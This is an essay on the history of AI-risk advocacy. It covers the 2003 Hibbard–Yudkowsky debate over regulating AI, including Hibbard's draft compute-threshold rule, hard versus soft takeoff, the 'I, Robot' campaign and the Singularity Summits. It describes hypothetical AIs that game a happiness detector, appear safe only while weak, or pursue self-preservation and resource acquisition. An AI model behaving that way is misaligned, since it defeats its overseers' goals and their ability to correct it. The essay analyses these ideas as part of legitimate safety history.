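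He added that choosing fair values would be the easy part, because anyone who knew how to give an AI any values at all would also know how to give it values that represented the whole human species, including its capacity to improve morally. He found it hard to believe that someone with this skill would use it for anything as "small and mean" as profit or military power.

This last step is the weakest in his argument. Knowing how to build a fair AI doesn't make anyone want to, and plenty of brilliant people have worked for selfish employers. Yudkowsky's reason was that anyone who deeply understands the Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard puzzle about cooperation, can find a way to cooperate in almost any real situation. But a person can understand the puzzle and still have no need to cooperate with people who can't retaliate.

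His better argument was that he knew of no guidelines that would make a project safe unless its researchers already understood enough to have written them. He could imagine safety rules simple enough for someone with no real understanding of intelligence to follow, but he could not write them. He admitted that his own theory was unfinished.

Yudkowsky then listed six assumptions he thought Hibbard was making and said he disagreed with all of them. Hibbard answered them one by one on 11 May.

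| What Yudkowsky thought Hibbard assumed | Hibbard's answer |
|---|---|
| AIs are just powerful tools that serve their users' short-term goals. | He never said "short-term". Intelligence includes understanding long-term effects. |
| An AI's power is proportional to its computing resources, and everyone has much the same theory. | Power also depends on efficient algorithms, but powerful organisations will obtain the essential ones. |
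| No AI improves itself rapidly, and there is no decisive "first" AI. | He didn't know where this came from. His book discussed how AIs would evolve. |
| Anyone can make an AI that does anything, because its morality is an easy problem. | He never said that building safe AI was easy. |
| Government workers can look at a design and tell whether it is safe. | People already expect government workers to do this for nuclear power. |
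| Officials can identify design choices over which society and the builders have a conflict of interest, and this conflict matters more than the builders' greater competence. | Some organisations will want AIs that maximise profits or win wars, and other people will suffer for it. |

Hibbard disowned the third and fourth assumptions, so the list was a bit unfair to him. The real dispute was over the last two. His nuclear comparison helps only partly with the fifth, because reactor inspectors know what to measure and nobody in 2003 knew what to measure in an AI. He later improved the answer by requiring designers to convince the inspectors before going ahead. This would stop a project whose designers couldn't explain it, but not the kind that worried Yudkowsky, where the explanation was persuasive but wrong.

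### Hard and soft takeoff

On 23 May Ben Goertzel, who was building an AI called Novamente, suggested that the two sides disagreed mainly about how fast AI would advance. Some people expected a hard takeoff, in which one AI improves itself very quickly after a radical insight. Others expected a soft takeoff, in which true AI arrives gradually and there is time for regulation and careful peer review. Goertzel thought Hibbard's proposals suited a soft takeoff and most of what the institute said suited a hard one. He expected a "semi-hard takeoff", which he didn't find very reassuring. Hibbard quoted Goertzel's message at the top of a long reply.

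Both sides had more or less confirmed this already. Yudkowsky had told Hibbard that he worried only about AIs that "go FOOM", his term for a hard takeoff, and that he might dismiss the others as ordinary politics. Durant Schoon, a list member who took the institute's side, had argued on 14 May that no regulatory guidelines could help once an AI began its rapid ascent.

Hibbard accepted the diagnosis and said he expected to wait decades for the first intelligent machines, then years or decades more for the singularity. He argued that a mind needs experience to become wise, and that a superintelligent mind might need more than people do, just as higher animals usually take longer to mature than lower ones. He also argued that current research was making no real progress on what he called the grounding problem, which is that a machine can't reason intelligently about horses until it connects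 the word to how horses look, sound and smell. The argument from animals is weak, because a machine might learn from many bodies at once or copy what another machine has learned.

Goertzel's distinction explains why one side talked about agencies and the other about design. But Yudkowsky and Hibbard also each played down a danger for reasons that had little to do with the speed of takeoff. A company whose AI served only its shareholders would be more dangerous in a hard takeoff, because nobody could take the power back afterwards. Yudkowsky set this danger aside because he thought people with such aims would never be able to control an AI. Builders could also make a fatal mistake during a soft takeoff. Hibbard worried less about this because he trusted a highly intelligent machine to work out what makes people happy.

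A legislature could also act before a hard takeoff began. Hibbard gave up that argument because he thought regulation would be counterproductive while nobody was close to real intelligence and should wait for a breakthrough. His plan therefore required a visible breakthrough and a long interval after it. Neither man wanted to regulate the research of 2003.

Hibbard answered some of the standard objections to regulation. To people who said that officials were too stupid to understand AI designs, he replied that some government employees had worked on the Manhattan Project. To the worry that rules would slow honest projects and let outlaws win, he replied that having to hide their computers and staff would slow the outlaws too. LessWrong's *regulation and ai risk*, a later overview, cites Kaushal and Nolan raising this second objection in 2015 and proposing government funding instead, possibly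 through an "AI Manhattan Project". Hibbard had also imagined a federal project on that scale, but he wanted regulation as well.

He had less to offer on countries that refused to regulate. He called this a disturbing problem and hoped that non-democracies would keep disappearing.

### "Name one specific regulation"

On 26 May Yudkowsky gave Hibbard a challenge that he said every advocate of regulation had so far failed. He asked Hibbard to name "one specific regulation, in enough detail to make it enforceable", that would improve the chances of a safe outcome if a government tried to enforce it. The request was fair, because until then Hibbard had described an agency but not its rules.

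Hibbard replied on 29 May with a draft rule, warning that he had no experience of politics, law or regulation and that professionals would have to refine it. The two-sentence rule applied to any machine that could perform at least *N* mathematical operations per second and that learned, meaning that its responses to inputs changed over time. It required such a machine to have human happiness as its only initial goal. A separate program, trained by experts in human behaviour, would measure happiness from people's faces, voices and body language.

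He guessed from various expert opinions that *N* might be 10<sup>15</sup>, a million billion. He wanted a limit high enough to leave ordinary software unregulated and low enough to cover anything much more intelligent than a person. Most weather models would be exempt at any speed because they don't learn. Harmless learning programs that needed more power could apply for exemptions.

He offered two versions of enforcement. In the strict version, only a government project could build learning machines above the limit, though private contractors could take part and several designs might compete. In the milder version, the government would also license outside projects and put inspectors on their design teams. The national academies of engineering and science would oversee reviews of every design. Treaties would ban military use of machines above the limit and set up bodies like the International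 Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, to coordinate the work between countries.

Hibbard proposed to start the search for illegal projects with chips, because few companies can make them, though anyone can buy them. Manufacturers would build a detector into every chip faster than *N* divided by 1,000 or 10,000. If the detector found that the chip was part of a large cluster working on one closely connected problem, the chip would stop unless the owner had an inspection certificate. Hibbard noted that this resembled a copyright-protection scheme he had publicly opposed. The police would also cultivate informers, since an ambitious project needs many people, who can fall out with each other or be bribed.

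The numbers show what he had in mind. He expected machine intelligence to appear first in a facility like the Earth Simulator, a Japanese supercomputer that performed about 4 × 10<sup>13</sup> operations per second. His limit was 25 times higher:

10<sup>15</sup> ÷ (4 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 25

So the rule would not have applied to the machine he used as his example, but it would soon have applied to others. In 2001 Yudkowsky had mentioned IBM's plan to build a computer that reached 10<sup>15</sup> by 2005.

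A limit on speed also goes out of date. Yudkowsky had estimated that a single chip in 2001 performed around a billion operations per second, and that this speed doubled every couple of years or so. At that rate, a chip would reach *N* after twenty doublings, in about 2041. Nvidia's B200, an AI chip introduced in 2024, already performs roughly 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second in the low-precision arithmetic that suits AI, so on an ordinary reading Hibbard's rule would now cover one such chip in a university laboratory. The comparison with the Earth Simulator is loose, because scientific computing uses more precise and more demanding operations, and Hibbard didn't specify in his draft which kind counted.

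The European Union's AI Act also uses a numerical threshold, but it measures total computation, whereas *N* measures speed. The Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A machine running at exactly *N* would need 10<sup>10</sup> seconds, or about 317 years, to perform that many operations. Ten thousand B200s running at full speed would need about six days.

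Under Hibbard's rule, a builder could stay just below the limit and train for longer. Under the European threshold, a builder who finds a more efficient method can make an equally capable model with less computation. Hibbard recognized a version of this second problem. One of his "wild cards" was that Novamente might reach human-level intelligence at 10<sup>11</sup> operations per second, one ten-thousandth of his limit. Another was a hypothetical in which Saddam Hussein bought a million PlayStation 2 consoles and hired geniuses to build an unsafe AI in Kazakhstan.

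Still, Hibbard answered more of the challenge than Yudkowsky had expected from anyone. The half of his draft about computing power could be enforced, at least roughly, because an official can count chips and operations without understanding how an AI thinks. But the half about goals, read literally, would have outlawed any fast machine that learned to predict text or fold proteins until somebody granted an exemption. It also specified the goal that every powerful AI must have, so if that goal contained a mistake, the law would have required every powerful AI to share it.

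### Happiness and the mannequins

Yudkowsky found the mistake the same day. An AI whose goal is to produce signs of happiness could drug everyone or replace people with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" that have happy expressions. Hibbard quoted the objection in his reply of 30 May. Yudkowsky added that the design would appear to work as long as the AI lacked the power to replace people or calculated that it would lose a fight with them. Tests on a weak AI would therefore not reveal the problem.

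Hibbard thought this objection described a stupid machine. He argued that an intelligent one would learn that people are happy when they have a loving family, enough food, freedom, friends and meaningful work, and unhappy when they are lonely or addicted to drugs. As an example, he said that he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but it never occurred to him to give her drugs or replace her with "a doll and a tape recording".

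Hibbard's answer assumes what he needed to prove. He cares about his wife and learns how she is from her voice, whereas the machine in his draft would aim only for the best reading on a happiness detector. It could understand that people don't want mannequins and still make them, because they produce the best reading. His complaint that the institute's own goal was too vague for anyone to check was stronger, but it didn't make his own goal any less dangerous.

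Hibbard and Yudkowsky had the same argument again in June 2006, after Yudkowsky asked in a draft book chapter whether such an AI would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. In *Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) objected that a superintelligence would not be fooled by pictures that any person could tell from a real face. He also pointed to a newer version of his idea, in which the machine would keep learning to recognise happiness, guided by people's agreement. Yudkowsky (2006) replied under the same subject line that nobody hands the AI its code to check for mistakes, because "The AI *is* the code." He argued that if the trained detector gives smiley faces a high score, the machine will pursue them, and by the time it can make them, people's disapproval will come too late to correct it. He saw no relevant difference in the newer version and no attempt to deal with the problems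 of the old one.

He said in the same message that he no longer held the ideas in *Creating Friendly AI* and would accept it as "a legitimate example of what not to do". His change of mind supports his claim that Congress would have been wrong to write it into law, but it is also a reason to be wary of trusting any one designer.

Hibbard seems to have changed his mind about some of this. His web page *The Reductionist Apocalypse* lists a piece from September 2012 called "The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column". He had first published the happiness proposal in that column. That December he became a research associate of the institute he had criticised.

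The mannequin example explains harm without malice better than almost anything the institute had written for newcomers. The goal sounds kind, the machine does exactly what its makers told it to, and everybody dies. A reader needs no special vocabulary to follow it. Yudkowsky came up with the example while attacking a specific proposal, which suggests that he found the argument easier to explain when he had a definite mistake to point to. But he was writing to a mailing list whose members mostly agreed with him.

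### Who needed to be told

The two men were choosing between audiences. If Yudkowsky was right that the outcome depended on whether the first few designers understood the problem, an advocate should spend years on a handful of gifted programmers, and a million mildly worried newspaper readers would add very little. He told Hibbard that he would be astonished if he could get people to understand the method even with their wholehearted cooperation. He saw "little or no hope" for anyone "vaguely interested and casually agreeable", and even a successful magazine article can make its readers little more than that.

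If Hibbard was right, those readers were essential because they vote, and the institute had spent three years writing for the wrong people. Most of those readers would not need to understand causal validity semantics. They would need to know about the danger, believe it was real, and want their representatives to act. A much smaller number of inspectors would learn the technical part.

Hibbard also thought the public would become alarmed whatever anyone wrote. Science fiction had already prepared people for dangerous machines, and once real ones began to surprise them, politicians would either ban AI or regulate it. He saw explaining the risks beforehand as a way to get public consent, and to get regulation instead of a ban. He argued that those who respected people enough to want them safe should also "respect them enough to get the public involved".

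Beliefs about takeoff therefore had a large influence on whether people tried to reach the public. Someone who expects a small project to cause a hard takeoff has little reason to write for the public and some reason to avoid frightening it, while someone who expects rich organisations to approach AGI slowly has good reason to write for it. If the first group's forecast is wrong, the group may be unable to correct course, because it will not have built the public support it would then need. Hibbard's forecast of who would build advanced AI has held up better, since large companies with enormous computing centres now lead the field.

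In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) found it hard to imagine the Singularity Institute beating Google, IBM, Microsoft, the Pentagon and the Japanese government to true AI. If it did, he expected the US government to take over the project. He cited the case of George Davida, a Wisconsin professor who applied for a patent on an encryption device in 1977 and, in Hibbard's account, was threatened with prison if he continued or publicised the work. Hibbard admitted that the government had since more or less given up trying to suppress such research.

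### The charge of contempt

When Hibbard put his critique on the web, he added a harsher complaint. He wrote that the institute's "contempt for the democratic process, based on contempt for the general public" stood out in the debate. It reminded him of arguing with Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s. He linked to two messages as evidence.

On 21 May, Samantha Atkins wrote that the vast majority of Americans believe in demons, can't find Iraq on a map and barely understand simple algebra. She told Hibbard that his faith in the masses was "touching" but that they didn't deserve it. Her message was contemptuous. Her argument was also poor, since people who can't do algebra have supported sensible laws on drinking water. But she signed with her first name and no title, and nothing in the message shows that she spoke for the institute.

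The other was by Yudkowsky, who signed as the institute's research fellow. On 29 May he wrote that "There is no divine right of democracy" and that voting doesn't make anyone infallible. He said Congress was dangerous because it was "not capable of understanding how little it knows", and that people with "the holy indignation of the voters" behind them lacked the humility before nature needed to survive the singularity. He also said Hibbard had just demonstrated one of democracy's fatal bugs.

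The message is about competence. A majority vote can't make a flawed design work, and Hibbard had just proposed making one compulsory, so Yudkowsky had a real example. He did not call voters stupid or say that their interests didn't matter. In 2001 he had even objected to regulation partly on ethical grounds, because "I have a bright idea, so give me power over others" tends to work badly as a social process. Hibbard had also cut both messages down to the passages he wanted readers to see.

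So the word "contempt" fits Atkins much better than Yudkowsky. But Hibbard was right to see a problem in the institute's plan to build a machine that would decide the future of everyone on Earth without asking them first. Good intentions don't remove that problem, and neither does a design that aims to represent the whole species, because the designers would still decide what counted as representing it. The tone made matters worse, because a 23-year-old with no degree was telling an elected legislature that it lacked humility, on behalf of an organisation that hoped to do the job itself. People complained about the institute's arrogance for years afterwards.

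Hibbard put the difficulty most clearly in *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, which he sent in May 2006 to the organisers of a conference at Stanford where Yudkowsky was due to speak. He asked whether the institute intended to build AI before anyone else and have it take over the world before governments could react. If not, he asked how anyone but a government could make other builders use a friendly design.

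## 2004–2008: A film campaign, public conferences and academic books

In the spring of 2004 the Singularity Institute appointed its first executive director, Tyler Emerson, and its first advocacy director, Michael Anissimov. That July, Twentieth Century Fox released *I, Robot*, an action film starring Will Smith and named after a book of stories by Isaac Asimov. The film gave them an opportunity for advocacy because it would get many people thinking about dangerous robots.

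### "3 Laws Unsafe"

Asimov's robots obey three laws. A robot may not harm a person or, by doing nothing, let a person come to harm. It must obey people unless that would break the first law, and it must protect itself unless that would break either of the others. The institute planned a website to argue that these laws could not make a real AI safe. A blogger copied its appeal for helpers in May under the title *3 Laws Unsafe* (2004). In the appeal, the institute acknowledged that Asimov had often explored how the laws fail, and promised to continue his tradition.

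*Asimov Laws* (2004), a short text on the same blog, lists the objections to the laws: they are too simple, open to interpretation, biased towards human ways of thinking, and "adversarial". The last objection reflects the idea in *Creating Friendly AI* that a machine should want to be kind, rather than obey a rule against its own wishes, but a newcomer couldn't have worked that out from the word "adversarial" alone.

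The site opened the day before the film. It offered articles by several authors, a weekly poll, a blog, a newsletter and a reading list. The press release, Emerson's *Singularity Institute Announces "3 Laws Unsafe" Campaign* (2004), called the film's constraints on robots "extremely dangerous" without explaining what would go wrong. It also did not acknowledge that Asimov had meant the laws to fail, and said only that people "often" took them seriously.

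Boing Boing, a popular blog, published Emerson's announcement without comment, as did the Foresight Institute in *Singularity Institute on "3 Laws"*. Slashdot, a news site for programmers, ran it with a film review in *I, Robot Hits the Theaters*, a post by tyleremerson and Rob Carr that drew 639 comments. The post had one paragraph about the campaign, followed by about a dozen about the film, which Carr had enjoyed.

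Many of the highly rated comments were about the film, including whether it was faithful to the book, where the script came from, and whether a good soundtrack is one that nobody notices. When readers discussed the laws, their main complaint was that Asimov had already made the same point. Several noted that he had deliberately put loopholes in the laws because he needed plots. *FAI FAQ draft*, a later history of Friendly AI on LessWrong, also describes him as using the stories to show how such simple rules could go wrong.

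So science fiction readers already knew the campaign's message. One commenter had met people who thought the laws were real, but they had usually never read the stories. Such people were more likely to be in the cinema than on Slashdot. To reach them, the institute asked supporters to print a flyer and hand it out at the film.

Roboticists didn't rely on the laws either. *The 3 Laws of Robotics*, a web page by a researcher at the University of Memphis, collects emails from people in the field. Maja Mataric of the University of Southern California wrote in one that nobody took the laws seriously enough to put them in a textbook. James Kuffner of Carnegie Mellon couldn't see how to encode "come to harm" in a computer. Aaron Sloman, a professor of AI at Birmingham, thought the laws unfair to robots. He added that more intelligent machines would be less likely to behave dreadfully, because they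 would have better goals to pursue.

Sloman's last point is the belief the institute most needed to challenge, and criticizing Asimov does not challenge it. A Slashdot reader reached a similar conclusion from the first law, reasoning that a robot can avoid only the harm it foresees, so "smarter AI robots are safer". That would be true of a robot that really had the goal of preventing harm, but the hard part is giving it that goal.

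Some readers came close to this without the site's help. One asked whether people could still limit an AI's decisions once it understood the world well enough to apply the first law. Another doubted that programmers who can't prevent simple memory errors could implement three very abstract rules perfectly. A third, in the same Slashdot thread (which also appears as Carr's *I, Robot Hits the Theaters*), opened the articles and called them "pretty worthless". This reader quoted a passage on "recursive self-enhancement", which was Good's argument from self-improvement and probably new to most filmgoers.

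The film's fame therefore spread the link widely but did little for the argument. The plot would have served the institute well, because it shows a machine doing harm without hatred. A central computer decides that people are a danger to themselves and orders its robots to confine them for their own protection. Giving away the ending on opening day would have been awkward, but the campaign could have used it a week later. Three years later, Abate's *Public meeting will re-examine future of artificial intelligence* (2007), a preview of an institute conference in the *San Francisco Chronicle*, described the film's robots as a "mob of killer machines" and left out the reason for their takeover.

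### The Singularity Summits

The institute's next public venture, a conference series, involved a much better-known figure, Kurzweil. His 2005 bestseller, *The Singularity Is Near*, predicted a Singularity around 2045, when people would merge with their machines and become enormously more intelligent. MIRI's *Singularity Summit* lists Kurzweil, PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel and the institute as the founders of the series.

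The first summit was a free one-day event at Stanford on 13 May 2006. *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13* (Yudkowsky, 2006), a forwarded press release, announced Kurzweil as the keynote speaker. Other speakers included Eric Drexler, Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and Douglas Hofstadter, who had organised the Stanford symposium of 2000. Sebastian Thrun, whose team had built a car that drove itself across the Mojave Desert, also spoke. Bill McKibben, a writer who opposed most of what the others hoped for, appeared as a life-size projection from Maine.

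The release listed a question for each of nine speakers. Yudkowsky's was how to shape the intelligence explosion for humanity's benefit, and Kurzweil's included how people would stay in control. Bostrom's was whether superintelligence would help reduce threats to human survival, such as a war fought with nanotechnology. He had already written that superintelligence might itself kill everyone, but the release omitted that warning.

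The event filled more than 1,800 seats and left another 1,000 people on a waiting list, according to a blog post quoted in Fight Aging!'s *Roundup on the Singularity Summit at Stanford*. That was more than twice the attendance in the year 2000. In the collected posts, Kurzweil talks about artificial blood, reversing ageing, and ending hunger and pollution, and nobody mentions that AI might be dangerous. *Fight Aging!* campaigns for longer lives and naturally chose posts on that subject, but a blogger could evidently attend the whole day and then write about immortality.

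The audience was more sceptical than the programme might suggest. One attendee complained that the loudest applause went to the speakers with the "most reactionary views". In *short attention span theater* (2006), Steve Jurvetson, an investor who also spoke, recalled that Hofstadter had drawn cartoons to refute Kurzweil's forecast that people would copy their minds into computers. The *San Francisco Chronicle* mentioned the danger in its preview, which the Center for Genetics and Society reposted. It quoted Yudkowsky as saying that the result could be very good, or "very, very bad if we get it wrong".

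Three days before the summit, Hibbard (2006) objected in *the Singularity Summit and regulation of AI* that none of the speakers would argue for government regulation of intelligent machines. Bostrom had written about regulating other technologies but not, as far as Hibbard knew, this one, and McKibben wanted to prohibit all of them. Hibbard proposed inviting James Hughes, who favoured regulation, and suggested that the Dalai Lama would also be an interesting speaker, as an ethical leader with a keen interest in science.

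The complaint was fair, whether or not one supports regulation. Someone who came away worried had heard the case for giving the technology up and for building it safely first, but not for inspectors and rules, which people usually ask for when an industry is dangerous.

The second summit took place over two days in San Francisco in September 2007. In *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA*, Emerson (2007) advertised seventeen speakers on the "promise and peril" of advanced AI for $50. The *Chronicle* expected more than 700 people, and a reporter who attended counted about 600. Hughes, now among the speakers, suggested that if AIs were as dangerous as nuclear weapons, perhaps only governments should own them.

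Ronald Bailey covered the conference for *Reason*, a libertarian magazine. His long article, *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* (Bailey, 2007), shows how much an attentive journalist could learn there. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave the most important talk for the risk argument. He argued that a self-improving AI would behave like the perfectly rational agent of economics textbooks, and would therefore have four drives: efficiency, self-preservation, acquisition and creativity.

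An AI with almost any goal will do better at it if it wastes nothing, keeps running, gets more resources and finds new methods. This reasoning generalises the institute's paint-shop example, and Brad Sherman missed it in his speech about unambitious computers three months later. The drive to acquire resources would make AIs dangerously competitive with people. However, the argument assumes that the AI pursues its goal relentlessly, and a machine that settled for a good enough result would have weaker drives of this kind.

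Bailey also reported disagreement at the conference. Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, doubted that progress was accelerating everywhere, because world output had grown at a steady rate for a century. Peter Voss, who ran an AI company, thought human-level AI was likely in less than five years. Bailey's own conclusion was about as close to acceptance as press coverage of the institute came in those years. He wasn't convinced that governments could keep AI under control, and concluded that people should hope for, and support, the institute's efforts to build a friendly AI first.

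Most coverage was much shorter. A wire story quoted Rodney Brooks, the MIT roboticist who gave the keynote, as saying that "We and our world won't be us anymore," and reported AI researchers' warning that it was time to develop ethical guidelines. China Daily's *Fear the machine* (2007) cut the story to three paragraphs and left out the warning, so the text gave no reason for the fear in its headline. A blogger who reposted more of the story titled the post *I think I saw this movie* (2007). HotHardware's *Holy Cow! It's A Computer.!Get In The Car!* called the participants "the slide rule/tin foil hat set" and joked that they had overdosed on *Star Trek*'s creator, but acknowledged that the questions were interesting.

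### Sharing a word with Kurzweil

Kurzweil brought the institute an audience it could not have gathered alone. He acknowledged the dangers of AI, but his account of them differed from the institute's. Hibbard quotes two passages from *The Singularity Is Near* in his message. In one, Kurzweil writes that no purely technical strategy can make AI safe, because a greater intelligence will always get around the measures of a lesser one. In the other, he expects AI to live in our bodies and brains, so that "it will reflect our values because it will be us".

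If the second passage is right, the problem of control nearly disappears. Hibbard replied that some people's values have made many others miserable, and that a few enormously intelligent people with ordinary competitive instincts could create a society most others would hate. The institute could raise a more basic objection, that somebody might build a separate machine before anyone had merged with a machine.

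Yudkowsky used his talk at the 2007 summit to separate three ideas that people had been calling the Singularity.

| School | Main figure | Central claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Kurzweil | Technology improves exponentially, so people can forecast when large changes will come. |
| Event horizon | Vinge | Once minds smarter than ours exist, people can no longer predict the future. |
| Intelligence explosion | Good | Intelligence that improves intelligence feeds on itself and leads to superintelligence. |

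The first two claims are hard to combine, since one includes dates and trends for a period that is unpredictable according to the other. Only the third describes the process that worried the institute, and it doesn't depend on Kurzweil's curves.

The distinction was useful, but listeners had trouble following it. Bailey wrote that, according to Yudkowsky, the schools supported one another without requiring one another. Corwin (2007), in *Impressions from the Singularity Summit 2007*, wrote that they could also contradict one another. She described the first school as the idea that futurism is "linear", which is nearly the opposite of exponential, and dismissed it as mostly absurd. She explained the intelligence explosion well, though, and thought it worth some people's time. If a sympathetic listener in the hall could misunderstand one of the three schools, people who only saw the word "singularity"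 in headlines weren't going to understand it correctly.

The next year, when an engineering magazine devoted an issue to the Singularity, Jason Kottke's blog described the subject simply as "Kurzweil's idea".

### The engineers' reply

The magazine, *IEEE Spectrum*, goes to members of the world's largest society of electrical engineers. For the June 2008 issue, its editors invited about six people, most of whom had not publicly taken a side, according to the magazine's press release on Nanowerk (2008). This was a better way to choose a panel than Hofstadter's in 2000.

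Glenn Zorpette's introduction in IEEE Spectrum, *Waiting for the Rapture*, treated the Singularity mainly as a creed for people afraid of dying. Zorpette asked why a mere journalist should doubt Kurzweil's view that some people then alive would live indefinitely, and answered, "Because we all know it's wrong." He gave one sentence to the possibility of people becoming prey, and credited it to science fiction writers. He acknowledged that some versions of the idea left out eternal life, and complained that the fixation on avoiding death kept the debate from being a real argument, but his introduction had much the same fixation.

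The science writer John Horgan called the Singularity "a religious rather than a scientific vision", a line that reached a general audience through Andrew Sullivan's blog. Horgan thought the longing for transcendence distracted people from serious problems such as terrorism, poverty and climate change.

The most detailed criticism came from Alfred Nordmann, the philosopher who had written up the European Commission's report on converging technologies. In *Singular Simplicity*, Nordmann (2008) compared his own life with his grandmother's. She was born in the 1880s and lived to see electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and the atomic bomb. He was born in 1956 and had seen computers spread, but little else that changed daily life as much. He argued that the steady doubling of computing power would run into physical limits, and that applying it to medicine or the brain was unjustified.

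Nordmann also suggested that the forecasts went unchallenged because they spanned several disciplines. A chip designer can spot an absurd claim about chips, but in a project that joins chips to brains, each expert has to trust the others, who also want the funding. If he was right, the public had even less chance of telling which experts to believe.

These are good arguments against Kurzweil's timetable, and they matter to the risk argument because a remote danger is less urgent. But they don't affect Good's reasoning. A machine that could improve its own design would be dangerous even if medicine had not advanced since 1956. A reader made this point in a comment under Nordmann's article the following year, saying that past acceleration was only supporting evidence and that the real question was whether people could build a self-improving AI.

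Brooks came closer to the institute's concern. In *I, Rodney Brooks, am a robot*, Brooks (2008) forecast a soft takeoff, arguing that powerful AI would not spring from a sudden "big bang" because it was already evolving together with people. At the 2007 summit he had said that an AI emerging by accident was about as likely as somebody accidentally building a 747 in the back yard. This is a persuasive argument against accidental AI, but the institute was worried about machines that people build on purpose and give the wrong goals.

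That year Gordon Moore, whose observation about computer chips is the basis of many of these forecasts, also told *Spectrum* he thought the Singularity was unlikely ever to occur, according to *The Naïveté of "Exponential" Growth* (2010).

In *IEEE Special Report On the Singularity*, jbcarr83 (2008) told Slashdot readers that most of the contributors expected the Singularity to happen. Brooks and the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi were all confident that machines would one day be conscious, and doubted only that people alive in 2008 would escape death by moving into a machine. They could therefore be counted as believers or skeptics, depending on whether a reader took the Singularity to mean conscious machines or escape from death.

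A few computer scientists distinguished deliberate harm from accidental harm, which the film campaign's press release had not done. In *What about the Singularity?* (2006), Benjamin Kuipers, who studied how machines might acquire common sense, imagined what an AI might do after a weekend of very fast thinking. It might destroy humanity, he wrote, "or do so accidentally while learning something else". He thought people in 2050 might laugh at this worry, as people now laugh at the fear that the first atomic bomb would set fire to the air. He added, "But perhaps not."

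### Bostrom, Rees and Posner

Scholars had meanwhile begun to discuss AI in books and papers about catastrophes in general. Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks* defined an existential risk as one that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. It listed badly programmed superintelligence among the possible causes, between the shutdown of a simulated universe and a genetically engineered germ. Bostrom's example was essentially the Riemann case from Yudkowsky's treatise, in which an AI uses up the solar system to do mathematics, but Bostrom used it to explain the danger clearly.

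Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) replaced the mathematics with a sillier example that was easier to remember, in which an AI whose top goal is to make paperclips turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. People have repeated the example ever since.

Bostrom complained in 2002 that there was more scholarly work on the dung fly than on threats to human survival, and wanted to raise public awareness of these threats. His papers appeared in an online journal founded by transhumanists and a volume of conference proceedings, so few members of the public saw them at first.

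Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, gave civilisation no better than even odds of surviving to 2100 in *Our Final Century* (2003; published in the United States as *Our Final Hour*). He briefly discussed superintelligent machines, including the idea that one might be the last invention people ever need to make. But he was much more worried about engineered diseases, and he publicly bet that by 2020 a biological attack or accident would cause a million casualties in a single event. Readers would have learned that a distinguished scientist took machine intelligence seriously, but not much about what could go wrong with it.

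Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge in Chicago and a leading figure in the economic analysis of law, suggested in *Catastrophe* (2004) that robots might surpass people within decades and have as little regard for us as we have for chimpanzees. He saw that a robot needn't be conscious to be destructive. But he also imagined robots that, like the resentful machines in the films, tired of taking orders from a dumber species. He seems to have relied mainly on Kurzweil for his knowledge of AI, though Bostrom and Yudkowsky had both published by then.

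Posner weighed the cost of a precaution against the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the probability of that harm. He did this in detail for asteroids, global warming, bioterrorism and a conceivable particle accelerator accident, but not for AI. The omission is understandable, because nobody could estimate the probability of harm from AI or had a precaution with a known cost. But a lawmaker who read Posner would have found no figures on AI to debate, although he provided them for asteroids.

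### Yudkowsky's second introduction

In June 2006 Yudkowsky posted drafts of two chapters for a book that Bostrom was editing with the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković. He called the chapter on AI the "new standard introductory material on Friendly AI" and asked people to link to it instead of *Creating Friendly AI*. Oxford University Press published the book, *Global Catastrophic Risks*, in 2008 with a foreword by Rees. Yudkowsky still had no degree, but his chapters appeared alongside those of specialists on volcanoes, pandemics and nuclear war.

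The AI chapter is about forty pages long, roughly a seventh the length of Yudkowsky's 2001 treatise. For the chapter, he dropped nearly all the coined terms and told stories instead.

Yudkowsky told a story about a neural network that the US Army supposedly trained to spot camouflaged tanks. It sorted the researchers' photographs perfectly but failed the Pentagon's tests. The photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and those without on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky used the story to show how a machine can pass every test its makers give it and still learn something other than what they intended. He admitted that he could find no first-hand report of the episode, so the story illustrates the problem but isn't evidence of it. Hibbard objected to the story appearing next to his proposal about human happiness, which had not relied on that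 kind of network.

Yudkowsky also wrote in the chapter that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but you are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else". The institute had needed a sentence like this since 2000. It was short enough for a newspaper to quote, and it made clear that an AI could be dangerous without resenting people.

In 2001 Yudkowsky had used psychology mostly to explain how an AI's mind would differ from a person's. The biggest change in 2006 was that he also used it to explain the reader's mistakes. He opens the AI chapter by warning that the greatest danger is that people decide too early that they understand AI. People guess what an AI will want by imagining themselves in its place, as old pulp magazine artists did when they drew alien monsters carrying off women in torn dresses. People also think of intelligence as a scale from the village idiot to Einstein,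 though those two would be almost at the same point on a scale that includes mice and superintelligences. A machine might therefore seem stupid for years and then pass the whole human range quickly.

The second chapter, on cognitive biases, hardly needs AI at all. It describes experiments and field studies from the previous few decades and applies them to disasters that could kill everyone. Several help to explain the reception of the AI argument:

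- **Availability.** People judge how likely something is by how easily they can recall examples. Those who have lived through small floods tend to treat them as the worst that could happen, and many decline flood insurance even when it is cheap. Nobody can remember an extinction.
- **Scope neglect.** Researchers asked people what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88.
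- **The conjunction fallacy.** In the early 1980s, professional forecasters gave a higher probability to a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in relations with the United States than other forecasters gave to a break alone. Extra detail made the story more believable, although it can only make it less likely.
- **Bystander apathy.** When smoke seeped into a room, 75 per cent of people who were alone reported it. Only 10 per cent did so when they sat with two actors who ignored it.

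Yudkowsky added that very large numbers of deaths seem to make people think in a different way. Someone who would never hurt a child will hear about human extinction and say that perhaps the species doesn't deserve to survive.

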